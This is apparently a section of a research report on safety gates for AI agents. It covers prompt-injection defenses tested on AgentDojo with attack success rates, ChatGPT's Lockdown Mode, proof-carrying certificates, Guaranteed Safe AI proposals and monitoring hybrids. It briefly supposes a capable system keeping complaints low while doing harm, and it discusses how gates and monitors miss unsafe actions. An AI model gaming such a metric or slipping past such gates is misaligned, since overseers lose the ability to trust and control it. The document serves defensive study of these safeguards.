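In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2026 on AgentDojo. They compared their own gate, PACE, with CaMeL, a 2025 design in which one model plans the task, a separate model reads untrusted text, and formal rules control where the data may go. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the success rate of the most effective group of attacks in parentheses. These worst-case rates are not comparable with the averages in the GPT-4o table.

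| Model | No defense | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% (48.0%) | 35.1% (0.3%) | 59.7% (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% (99.8%) | 60.0% (28.1%) | 75.3% (5.1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% (100%) | 57.0% (36.1%) | 72.1% (8.1%) |

PACE lowered the agents' scores by at most three points, far less than CaMeL or the rule sets tested with GPT-4o did. But the full formal guarantee applies to a different version of PACE from the one in the table.

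PACE combines two checks. A flow check looks for any path by which untrusted text or protected data could reach a harmful action, and proposes cutting it, usually by blocking the call. An authority check determines what the call would do and whether the user's request permits it. The certified version requires a call to pass both checks, but the tested version can restore a call that the flow check blocked if the authority check approves it. That call is within the user's request, but PACE no longer guarantees that no dangerous path leads to it.

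Li and colleagues also switched the checks on separately for a selection of AgentDojo tasks with the Qwen model:

| Checks in use | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.4% |
| Flow check only | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Full tested version | 67.2% | 0.0% |

With the flow check alone, the agent lost more than four in five of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. With the authority check, which stopped the same attacks, it lost about one in six. Nobody has reported how many tasks agents complete under the certified version, but since it blocks everything that either check blocks, the completion rate would probably be close to 13.6% or lower.

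On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the flow check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. On a selection of tasks, the agents completed 66.7% without a gate, none with the flow check alone, and 33.3% with the full tested version. On the complete benchmark, the same model lost only about three points with PACE. Li and colleagues note that the selection has a different mix of tasks, so the loss can vary widely even within one benchmark.

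### Model, tasks and rules

The tests differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures can mislead. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied the same five rules to recorded AgentDojo runs from many models. The rules required prior approval for risky actions such as deleting data, moving money or sending files out. The recordings contain no approvals, so in effect the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

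Without an attack, the rules flagged 36 of 123 GPT-4o runs, or 29.3%. Across 22 models, the share ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. The share varied much more by type of task than by model. For GPT-4o, the rules flagged 79.2% of banking runs but only 11.1% of travel runs, because banking tasks usually involve moving money. A flagged task could still be completed if a person approved the action or the agent found another way.

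The choice of model matters more when the defense changes how the agent has to work. CaMeL lowered Qwen-3.8-27B's score on AgentDojo by 27 points but GPT-5.6 Luna's by only 17. On AgentDyn, however, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.8% of tasks without a defense and none with CaMeL. A more capable model therefore does not guarantee that a strict design will work on a new set of tasks.

Rule design can matter as much as either of these. GPT-4o completed nearly twice as many of the same tasks when provenance rules replaced the information-flow rules. However, provenance rules take more work, because someone has to define which records count as trusted, what each tool can do and how users may describe a target. The researchers wrote these definitions for a known set of tools. A company whose employees connect new tools every week would have to keep updating the definitions, as with an allowlist, or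 have an AI model write them.

### Products that switch features off

A company can remove the features that are hardest to control instead of writing rules for individual calls. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that does this to prevent hostile text from causing data leaks. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI turns off some features entirely where it can't provide a strong guarantee.

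ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode disables agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, ChatGPT also can't download files or show web images in ordinary answers, and search results may be outdated or missing. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that users give up useful features for this protection.

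OpenAI offers the setting on business accounts and on both free and paid personal accounts, but recommends it only for people and organizations with sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Users who leave it off keep the features it would disable, along with the risk of data theft. The design is the reverse of Windows' Smart App Control, which turns itself off for users whose work it would often interrupt.

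Even with these restrictions, Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee that data exfiltration cannot happen", OpenAI said, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features can still carry data out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that in November 2026 researchers found a gap in the mode and OpenAI patched it.

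Agents can't complete any of the tasks that need the missing features, whereas GPT-4o could still complete a third of its tasks on AgentDojo even under the information-flow rules.

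## Whether AI-written proofs shrink the loss

Most of the gates in the agent tests evaluate each call themselves, so their rules have to be simple enough to decide when the call is made. Ciliberto and colleagues instead have the agent supply a proof with each call, so it can take only the actions its prover can prove safe. Nobody has to trust the prover, so an operator can replace it with a stronger one, and the gate will accept more safe actions with the same guarantee.

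### Which losses depend on the prover

Better provers directly reduce only the losses that occur because a proof is missing or arrives too late. They can't prove that a hotel rated 6.8 meets a clause requiring at least a 7, they don't change how much risk a rule allows, and they have nothing to prove if nobody has written a specification.

AI-written proofs can help indirectly where designers made a rule stricter than necessary to keep it easy to check. To hold a family to its budget of 2,000 euros, a simple gate might allow four payments of up to 500 euros each. It would then block a 900-euro hotel that the family can afford. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent freely chooses the amounts and order of payments, and proves for each payment that the total, including fees, stays within the budget. AI-written proofs could also let engineers replace coarse models with more precise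 ones, much as solver proofs made up for the coarse ranges in the Linux verifier. But if engineers chose pessimistic assumptions because they don't know how well the brakes work, they need measurements, which a prover can't supply.

### Correct programs without proofs

The best evidence on provers comes from programming benchmarks that count both the programs that pass their tests and the programs that a model can prove correct. A certificate gate would block programs that pass their tests but that the model can't prove correct. Some of these contain bugs that the tests missed, but the rest are correct and would be falsely rejected.

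*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 small tasks in Lean, such as removing the item at a given position from a list. That task's specification requires the result to be one item shorter, with everything before the position unchanged and everything after it moved up one place. The researchers tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs. With one attempt at each, the best general model, OpenAI's o3, wrote code that passed the tests in 72.6% of tasks but found a proof in 4.9%.

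Seven months later, the company Harmonic had nearly closed this gap. Shanker (2025) reported in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* that the company's prover had proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved another 23 by finding counterexamples. The 96.8% counts both, although a gate would rightly refuse the 23 programs whose statements were disproved. Even if the remaining six statements are all true, a gate with this prover would have refused only 6 of 166 correct programs, or 3.6%. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a system called EasyProver has since proved or disproved all 189.

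*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task with 161 problems, also in Lean. The model reads a description in English, writes its own specification and must prove it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. The first systems completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer coding agents, and the best, based on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59.

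Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the reference specifications rather than difficulty with proving. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. When the same agent could prove its programs against its own specifications, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 solvable problems, or 96.2%. This figure counts only specifications that the agent judged to be valid readings of the description. The researchers inspected its solutions and arguments and found these judgments reliable.

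The largest collection, the vericoding benchmark, has 12,504 specifications. The model writes both the program and its proof from a specification, so it can change the program to make the proof easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus hand most of the proof to an automatic solver, so the model needs to supply only hints, such as loop invariants, while a Lean proof has to contain more of the steps.

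*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reused 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them in the original setup and 95.0% when it could reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library.

The most direct measure of false rejections comes from VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 programming problems in Rust. Each problem comes with a correct program and a proof of its correctness, so any failure to find a proof is a false rejection. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 could write working code for 92.18% of the problems, but given the correct program and its specification, it found a proof on the first attempt for only 13.95%. A gate that relied on those proofs would have rejected 86% of the correct programs. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all the problems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).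 They translated the programs into Lean and let Claude Opus 5.5 revise each proof up to 40 times.

| Benchmark | What the model had to deliver | First result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% | 100% proved or disproved |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proof | 0.6% | 36.6% (96.2% with the model's own valid specifications) |
| Vericoding, Lean tasks | Program and proof | 27% | 95.0% of 423 tasks |
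| VeriContest | Proof for a correct program | 13.95% | 100% |

One VeriContest program reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly moving the last remaining digit to the end of the result. From 123 and 0 it goes to 12 and 3, then to 1 and 32, and ends with 0 and 321. To prove the program correct, Opus 5.5 had to find a loop invariant. It found that neither number is ever negative and that continuing from any of these pairs leads to the right answer. The proof took it about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

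Benchmark results may overstate how well provers do on other code. EasyProver, which settled everything in VERINA, could neither prove nor disprove almost half of a sample of 2,000 statements about 1,257 translated programs. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those in the "explicit contracts" category. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results apply to their customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

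### From theorems to actions

In November 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs of mathematical theorems that had long been open. A theorem needs only one proof, and its statement stays the same during the search, but an agent that books hotels needs a new proof for every call, and the price may change while the prover is working. The agent's proof also depends on a model of the booking service, which may be wrong, whereas a theorem depends only on definitions.

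Skill at proving mathematical theorems doesn't automatically carry over to proving programs correct. *Eureka* (2026) lists four provers trained for mathematics that prove between 15.9% and 24.3% of the VERINA benchmark, while agents that revise their work after feedback from Lean all prove at least 84.7%.

### Proofs that arrive too late

In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, the gate regularly reads the state of the system and carries out its own control steps between the agent's calls. Each request specifies the reading it relies on and a number of control steps, n. The proof must show that the call is safe in every state the system could reach within n steps of that reading. If more than n steps have passed by the time the checker accepts the proof, the request has expired.

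The agent can choose a larger n, but then it has to prove more. Suppose a booking tool charges the current price of a hotel, which is 850 euros and can rise by up to 5 euros a minute. The family has 900 euros left. The table uses the proof times that Serbanuta and colleagues measured on VeriContest:

| Proof time | Highest possible price by then | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 minutes (median) | 867 euros | Yes |
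| 8.4 minutes (nine in ten take less) | 892 euros | Yes |
| 69.7 minutes (slowest) | 1,198.50 euros | No |

If the agent allows for more than ten minutes, the price could exceed the budget, so the statement it has to prove is false and no prover can prove it. The hotel may well still cost 850 euros an hour later, but the agent has to read the price again and start over.

The agent also can't finish all its proofs in advance, because each one must rely on a reading taken after the previous call. At the VeriContest average of 4.3 minutes, a task with ten calls would take 43 minutes of proving. But many calls should be much easier to prove than a program. In the travel example, the proofs are one-line scripts that rely on Lean's automation, and Ciliberto and colleagues expect agents to reuse proved facts, such as the maximum fee a payment service can charge. Proofs about complex systems can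 take longer. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports an average of 97 seconds for each of 72 intermediate results in one project, but 706 seconds in RustBelt, which concerns the safety of the Rust language.

The vericoding results show how much a deadline can cost. The table gives the share of tasks solved within a given number of calls to the model:

| Calls allowed | GPT-5.4, all 423 tasks | GPT-5.4, 62 tasks on very large numbers | GPT-5.4-mini, all 423 tasks |
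|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.3% | 19.4% | 36.6% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| 30 | 89.6% | 67.7% | 48.7% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 87.1% | 57.0% |

A gate that cut off the search after 20 calls would have blocked 42 of the 62 tasks on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 solved 34 of those 42 within the next 30 calls. The smaller model gained far less from extra time, so an operator who chooses a cheaper prover may lose more tasks.

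### What a proof costs

Proofs are now cheap compared with the work of human specialists. Serbanuta and colleagues paid a median of $1.20 per proof and $1,792 for the whole benchmark. Repeating the benchmark with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, and using Opus 5.5 only for the theorems Luna failed to prove cost about $643, although some sessions left no usage record. At $1.20 per proof, an agent that needs a proof for each of 30 calls would spend $36. That is too much for booking a train ticket but very little for changing a bank's payment software.

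Failed proof searches cost the most. In tests by Sosso and colleagues, a typical proof attempt with Claude cost $1.17, while attempts that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each. With the open model Kimi K2.5, successful attempts used at most about 1.9 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while failed ones used 17 to 20 million. An operator may therefore spend more on actions the gate blocks than on those it allows.

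One remedy is to search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, as Aristotle and EasyProver do. The search can then end early if the statement is false. A refusal is also more useful to the agent when it comes with a counterexample, which shows that the agent has to change the action. A failed search doesn't show whether another attempt would work.

### When the rule is wrong

As Gabbay points out, a valid certificate doesn't show that the specification was the right one. People easily get specifications wrong. In CLEVER, small mistakes in Lean, such as missing parentheses, accounted for 48 of the 80 faulty references.

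In 15 of them, the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the travel contract, the correct rule would be "if the passport has gone to anyone, the recipient was the consulate". The faulty version would be "the passport has gone to someone, and the recipient was the consulate". This is false until someone has received the passport, so the contract could never start and the family would lose the whole trip. An error that makes a rule too loose gives false assurance. If the author requires a rating of at least 7 for some booked hotel instead of every booked hotel, one good booking lets the agent book any hotel for the other nights.

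People are more likely to notice a rule that is too strict than one that is too weak, because an overly strict rule makes proofs fail. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude proved a program correct against 13 of the 17 reference specifications whose errors made them too weak, but against only 21 of the other 64 faulty entries. Stronger provers will not correct this imbalance and may worsen it, because they more reliably find the proofs that a weak rule permits.

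An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* measured how often unsafe actions by a file-handling agent passed a safety check. A gate with Lean-checked conditions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the researcher had inserted and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The other third got past the gate because its conditions were incomplete. The researcher could identify the missing clauses from the log and add them, but in ordinary use somebody would first have to notice that an accepted action was harmful.

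AI models may turn out to be better than people at writing specifications. In 2025, o3 wrote a correct and complete specification for 52.3% of VERINA's tasks, and a year later GPT-5.5 scored 48.31% on VeriContest. But on CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that Sosso and colleagues counted as valid for 157 of 161 problems, after they added guidelines and examples to its instructions. These specifications describe what one short function should return. A company's policy for an AI agent covers many more situations, and often leaves open how to interpret a rule.

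### Turning written policies into rules

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had AI models translate a policy with 88 rules into Cedar, a language Amazon developed for access rules. The policy was for agents that work with medical records. One model wrote the formal rules, a program checked them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the original text. Other researchers had already formalized 23 of the 88 rules by hand.

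Mondl and colleagues then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of agents at work, adding some rules that another model had copied from the code of the agents' tools. The rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs (97.7%) in which an agent tried to change a record, and all 99 such runs in which the prompt was designed to provoke a violation. A gate that blocks ordinary and manipulated requests at such similar rates would be of little use in a hospital, even if every refusal followed the policy.

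Many of the agents probably did break the policy, so the 97.7% isn't a false rejection rate. Two rules fired most often, with 416 denials each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before changing a record, and the other requires confirmation of the change. A live agent could do both after a refusal, much as the customer-service agents did when a gate required the customer's consent. But Mondl and colleagues replayed finished recordings, which gave the agents no chance to try again, and did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. They counted a higher block rate as a better result even for ordinary tasks, because they wanted to show that their rules covered more of the policy.

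The paper warns that overly narrow rules can make an agent so much less useful that developers turn the protection off. A second model is supposed to catch such rules, but the paper does not report how often it does or how many of the translated rules were wrong.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing a contract on cases before anyone signs it. An AI model would draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants. If the travel contract required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the model might present a trip in which the family lands two days after its hotel booking ends, and the family could then add the missing clause. Ciliberto and colleagues also want researchers to use such cases to measure how often contracts capture what people intended, and to compare the total cost with that of other safeguards on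 the same tasks.

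## Useful actions for which no safety specification exists

The family in the travel example can add its missing clause because flights and hotel nights have dates, which a formula can compare. Nobody knows how to write a safety formula for much of what people ask of a general AI system, such as advice about a symptom or help with a difficult letter. A gate that accepts only certified actions would block all of these requests, however strong its prover.

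### Proposals to gate general AI by proof

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should act only through "provably compliant systems", with proofs that extend down to the chips and sensors. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro described the central part as a gatekeeper that, like the gate in the travel example, lets a solution through only if it has a valid proof.

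*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) broadens the requirement of proof into a family of designs. Each design has a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier can give a proof or a weaker guarantee, either an upper limit on the probability of harm or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time increases.

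Every such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

### Six tasks, from easy to hard to specify

| Task | What a formal rule can require | What it leaves out |
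|---|---|---|
| Controlling a power grid | No line exceeds its maximum load | Little, once people have agreed who loses power first in a shortage |
| Changing a program | The new version gives the same results as the old one | Whether a new feature is what users wanted |
| Sending an e-mail | The sender may share this data with this recipient | Whether the text misleads or hurts the reader |
| Giving medical advice | The dose is below the maximum and suits the patient's other drugs | Whether this is the right treatment |
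| Persuading someone | Every figure in the message matches its source | Whether the message informs or manipulates |
| Doing open-ended research | Experiments use only approved materials | What people will do with the results |

Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and now carries 70, and demand can add at most 20 before the next check. A controller can prove that it is safe to send another 10 megawatts through the line. The proof requires an upper limit on demand, but not an explanation of why demand changes.

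Specifications are also easier to write for programs when there is something to compare the program with. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of translating code from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust version to behave the same as the C version and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do.

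A system can have a specification even if one of its parts doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car without formally defining correct object recognition. Similarly, the gates in the agent tests controlled recipients and data without defining a good e-mail, but they would have let an agent send a cruel message to the right person.

The paper's example specification for medical advice requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments. Someone would still have to turn this verbal goal into something a checker can verify.

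### What a proof about people would have to model

To prove that medical advice is safe, a prover would need a model of the human body, facts about the patient, and a model of what the patient will do with the advice. The last is especially difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people by a set of possible behaviors, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the proof to cover them all.

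Suppose an AI system tells a patient to take one tablet a day. If the proof must cover a patient who takes the whole packet at once, it fails for every drug that is dangerous in that quantity. If the modelers leave this behavior out, the safety check can approve the advice, but the proof doesn't cover a patient who misreads it. Adding more patient behaviors to the model strengthens the guarantee but blocks more useful advice.

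The word "harmful" is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and note that people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful doesn't help much, because researchers can't reliably extract beliefs from such models. Designers can use a measurable substitute for harm, such as complaints, but a capable system may find ways to keep complaints low while doing harm. They can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, for instance that the system must have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world, but this would rule out most useful advice.

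Persuasion is harder still, because its purpose is to change what someone thinks or does. A model that doesn't specify how the reader will react can't be used to distinguish a fair argument from a manipulative one. To limit hidden influence, Ammann proposes that the gate accept a solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI system can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. The rule could be relaxed to allow some choice, but picking one of 1,024 acceptable itineraries conveys 10 bits, and a persuasive letter has far more acceptable versions. One commenter suggested treating any message below a certain number of bits as safe, but acknowledged that nobody knows the right number.

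In open-ended research, nobody knows the results in advance, so a specification mostly has to restrict the methods. Omohundro suggests limiting machines that make DNA to a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Such a list suits research badly because researchers often aim to make new sequences.

AI models could write some of the missing world models, but someone has to judge whether those world models are right. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that existing measures often assume a correct reference model. It adds that the correct model is indeterminate in some situations.

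### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson has argued that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI. Some of the answers in Ammann's reply to Dickson and other critics protect the guarantee by giving up useful behavior.

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a simplified model and not to the world. Ammann agrees, but replies that the model can be imprecise as long as everything it states is true. For example, it may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This answers the objection about the guarantee but, like the pessimistic assumptions about brakes, it blocks some useful actions that are safe. If a machine is safe only up to 45 degrees, the gate will prevent it from being switched on, even if it never actually gets hotter than 40.

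Dickson also objects that a proof would need detailed data about the present state of the world, which nobody can collect for something as complex as a human body. Ammann replies that a proof often needs only a bound on what can happen, not an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no combination lets the virus into a cell. This doesn't require simulating a whole body.

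Ammann concedes that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that a test for binding alone would flag many useful drugs. Ammann proposes developing an antibody against each flagged protein and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody works against its protein. This would recover some of the lost medicines, but Ammann acknowledges that it is not yet possible.

The third dispute concerns physical machines. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but, as Dickson points out, their proof didn't cover the landing or the possibility of a defective transistor. Ammann would add a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more cautious mode if they don't match. This makes accidents less likely but doesn't extend the proof to the physical world. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind,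 whose developers approximated the bat's soft rubber in a simulation with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified error limit.

Critics also doubt that proofs can cover more than short periods. Ammann replies that a short proof is enough if a backup controller can still recover afterwards, as in Black-Box Simplex. This could preserve much useful behavior in a power grid, where operators can often reverse a bad decision, but it does little for e-mail, because a message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

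Two other replies mainly concern the strength of the guarantee. Ammann answers the objection that absolute proof is impossible by arguing that a proven limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of overheating, is also a guarantee. Accepting a 1% risk would also allow more actions. When Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, Ammann points to cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, neither of which makes any additional action provable.

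Dickson expects AI to help with proofs long before it helps with models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and specifications soon and to find counterexamples, while people review the results. If Ammann is right, AI could help write many of the specifications that are missing today because they take too much work. But an assistant can't settle what "manipulative" should mean when the people reviewing its draft disagree.

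### Can many narrow systems replace a general one?

Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Defenders argue that many narrow certified systems could together do a wide range of valuable work. Ammann's examples include power grids, supply chains, verified hardware and software without exploitable bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues add machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens.

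Some of these systems would do useful work directly, and others would mainly protect people from attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. Both could be very valuable, but neither would give a patient the advice that a strict gate refused. Omohundro goes further and argues that an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved just as well. That holds only for problems that someone can state formally, which excludes much of what the table above lists.

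One commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work such systems could cover, and none of the replies gave a figure. Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility but to the dangers of general AI when they discuss importance. The complaint is fair with regard to lost usefulness, because the domains with the best prospects for proof are not the ones where people now use chatbots most freely.

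### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed and initially led. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

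In November 2025, ARIA canceled the £18 million part of the program that was to develop specialized AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. A gatekeeper is harder to sell when customers can already use powerful models without one.

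Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The program runs until the end of 2027. The plan's long list of possible later applications includes grid planning, medical devices and hospital triage, but not conversation or persuasion. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics may have to show consistency instead of correctness. Such a certificate wouldn't show that acting on the model is safe.

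ARIA's cybersecurity work has £20 million in funding, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and ARIA now accepts proposals continuously. Teams build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. This work moves the program toward tasks that are comparatively easy to specify.

The earlier physical applications have produced mostly preparatory results. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical work, some of it finished, on subjects such as certifying AI agents. ARIA has apparently not yet reported a gatekeeper that controls a working grid or supply chain, so the program has not measured how much useful behavior one would block.

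### A limit on the probability of harm

If nobody can write a specification, a system might still estimate the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when such an estimate can serve as a guarantee. Developers need data that contain information about harm, though they don't need a formula that defines it. The paper leaves open how to get such data.

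The system keeps a collection of theories about the world and updates the probability of each one as data come in. One of them is true, but nobody knows which. The gate therefore uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable and divides each theory's probability by the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. A theory counts if the result is at least α, a number that the designer picks. Here is an invented example for one action:

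| Theory | Probability | Divided by total so far | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 25% | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 10% | 0.11 | 8% |
| D | 5% | 0.05 | 40% |

With α = 0.2, the gate includes only theories A and B, and its risk estimate is 2%. With α = 0.1 it also includes C and the estimate is 8%, and with α = 0.04 it adds D and the estimate is 40%. If the gate refuses everything above 5%, the action passes only when α = 0.2. It would also pass if the gate used the average risk over all theories, which is 3.9%.

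Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true theory is in the collection from the start and α is smaller than δ times that theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gate never underestimates the risk of any action. The certificate is weaker than a proof of safety because it permits some risk and can be wrong with probability up to δ.

### How the threshold changed the reward

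Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small game with ten possible actions. Each action has a known list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn points. The agent learns the rule by playing for up to 25 turns, but if it earns more than a certain number of points in one turn, the game explodes and ends. High rewards are therefore dangerous, unlike in most of the shielding experiments, where failures also lowered the score. They designed the game this way to represent conflicts such as the one between profit and safety.

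Each setting ran for 10,000 games. A gate given the true risks allowed almost no explosions when its threshold was low. A gate that used the average over all theories also prevented explosions at low thresholds, but it often allowed them at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the gate given the true risks.

When α was close to zero, the cautious gate blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little, even with a higher threshold. Larger values of α let the agent earn more, but with a threshold of 10% and a high α, rewards began to fall again because explosions ended so many games early. The risks add up over a game, as they do with shields that check each step separately. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 turns would explode in 93% of games.

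The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. There are 1,024 possible hidden rules, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At intermediate values of α, the cautious gate performed much like the gate that used the average, but the theorem provided no guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems. However much data the system has, some simple theory may fit all of it and still predict that a harmless action is harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior, which would give the system evidence against such theories.

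### Comparing an answer with silence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes this type of gate in its proposal for "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. Scientist AI would block another AI system's action if the estimated risk of harm crossed a threshold. It could also reject questions whose premise it rates as almost impossible, which might hinder researchers exploring an unlikely hypothesis. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most designs with built-in safety guarantees either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how developers train leading models.

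*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the gate so that it withholds an answer only if answering would raise the probability of harm by more than a set amount compared with not answering. This could make a large difference for medical advice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of serious harm if the system gives no answer and an 8% risk if it recommends seeing a doctor today. A gate with a fixed limit of 5% would block the recommendation, but the new rule would allow it because seeing a doctor lowers the risk.

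However, the new guarantee covers a different danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse. It also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could be the main risk when a patient asks about a rare disease. The paper is theoretical and gives no figure for how many harmless answers the gate would withhold.

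## Combining certificates with monitoring

A gate can keep its certificates and still let some uncertified actions run, if something else limits the harm they can do. In such a hybrid design, certified actions run at once, and the operator has four ways to treat the rest:

| Treatment of an uncertified action | What the operator can still rely on | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run it under checks that can stop it | The action never breaks the rules that the checks cover | Certainty that it will finish |
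| Run it where damage is contained or reversible | Nothing outside the boundary changes, or the operator can undo the changes | Protection for whatever is inside the boundary |
| Let a monitor decide | A measured rate of misses | Any guarantee about a single action |
| Ask a person | The judgment of someone who may know what the action is for | Any guarantee about a single action |

Certified actions keep their proofs, but guarantees about the whole task get weaker when a monitor can also approve uncertified actions. In the travel example, if the monitor wrongly approves an uncertified payment of 2,500 euros, the family exceeds its 2,000-euro budget even if every other payment had a valid proof. The gate can refuse later payments, but that doesn't recover the money already spent.

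### Checking a program while it runs

The Linux verifier has to finish all its safety checks before a program starts, whereas *Rex* leaves some checks until the program is running. *Rex* reports 72 changes in popular eBPF projects where developers rewrote a safe program only to get it past the verifier. Most often, they split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits.

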